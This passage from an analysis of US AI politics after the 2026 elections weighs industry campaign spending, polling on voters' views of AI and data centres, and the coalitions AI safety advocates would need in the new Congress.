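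The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that had praised the FRONTIER Act in July, spent a total of about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". A group can apparently support a narrow safety bill and still campaign against the politicians most eager to restrict AI, so safety advocates have good reason to agree with it on specific bills and expect nothing more.

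### What voters think

By election day, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count.

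These figures explain why politicians have become nervous, but they are weak evidence of public concern about catastrophic risk. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about her electricity bill. The second poll also asked about AI and data centres in a single question, so its results don't separate her from someone who fears superintelligence. Its respondents came from the electorate that had just given Democrats both chambers.

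The Future of Life Institute provides the most direct evidence on opinion by party. In its October 2025 polling, 70 percent of Republicans said oversight of AI companies was extremely or very important, almost exactly the same share as voters in general. In May 2026, it reported that 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before companies release them. The institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes an earlier survey that asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements, in which 69 percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe.

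The institute campaigns for all of these policies, and it published the May poll in the same week as the news of the Humans First letter. People also tend to support safety tests when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. Still, the surveys had consistent results, and the exit poll, which the institute did not run, supports them. Most Republican voters probably don't object to testing, but none of these polls shows whether they would vote against a Republican who opposed it.

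Some Republican professionals now think their party misjudged AI as an issue. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that the party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Joynes represents technology clients, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the public's hostility to AI. If other Republicans agree with her, Toscano's argument at NatCon against the race with China may get a wider hearing than it did in 2025.

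### Who is pivotal in the new Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will control the agenda in both chambers and hold 56 Senate seats, but Trump will still be president. The most useful ally now depends on whether safety advocates want to block a bill, investigate a company or pass a law.

Preemption has become much easier to block. The opponents of the 2025 moratorium needed Republican senators to defeat it, but a new preemption bill would first have to get past Democratic leaders. The most important allies for blocking one are therefore groups that Democrats listen to, such as unions and civil rights groups. But safety advocates can't count on every Democrat. Jimmy Panetta of California, who had nearly $600,000 of support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation. If Democratic leaders consider a compromise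 with the industry, fairness-and-bias advocates could help stop it.

Congressional investigations don't need Republican votes or Trump's signature either. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised technology executives so many subpoenas that "they are going to need to plant new forests." Committees could ask for records about loss of control and about discrimination in the same hearing, without safety or fairness-and-bias advocates having to give up anything. Investigations are probably the easiest place for the two movements to work together in 2027.

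To pass a law, however, safety advocates would still need at least four Republican senators, or eleven if Trump vetoes the bill. Conservative allies are pivotal in both cases, and they may be more necessary than before because the election removed some of the Republicans who were easiest for Democrats to work with. Collins, whose support had given the moratorium's opponents their majority, lost her seat in Maine. Many of the 44 Republicans who remain have more to fear from a conservative primary challenger than from a Democrat in November. An endorsement from Bannon or the Institute for Family Studies could reassure them in a way that one from the ACLU could not.

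Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same calculation after the election. He said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and that its supporters should seek a broad coalition. Although he has an interest in a coalition broad enough to weaken the rules, he is right about the number of votes needed.

The two groups of allies could therefore influence the same bill at different stages. Civil rights groups and unions can influence what Democratic committee chairs put into it, and conservatives can influence whether it gets past the Senate and the president. A chair who adds rules on algorithmic discrimination might keep the first group but lose the four Republicans. If the chair leaves those rules out, Casar and other progressives might prefer a different bill. Trahan's November outline avoids part of this problem by setting a federal floor, which leaves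 stricter state laws on discrimination in force. At least one conservative group, the Institute for Family Studies, had asked for such a floor in September.

Casar wants Democrats to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and had support from Public First, has promised to seek federal standards for generative AI. Neither has shown how to get a Republican president to sign such legislation. The industry is also planning for a long contest. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose the candidates the industry supports.
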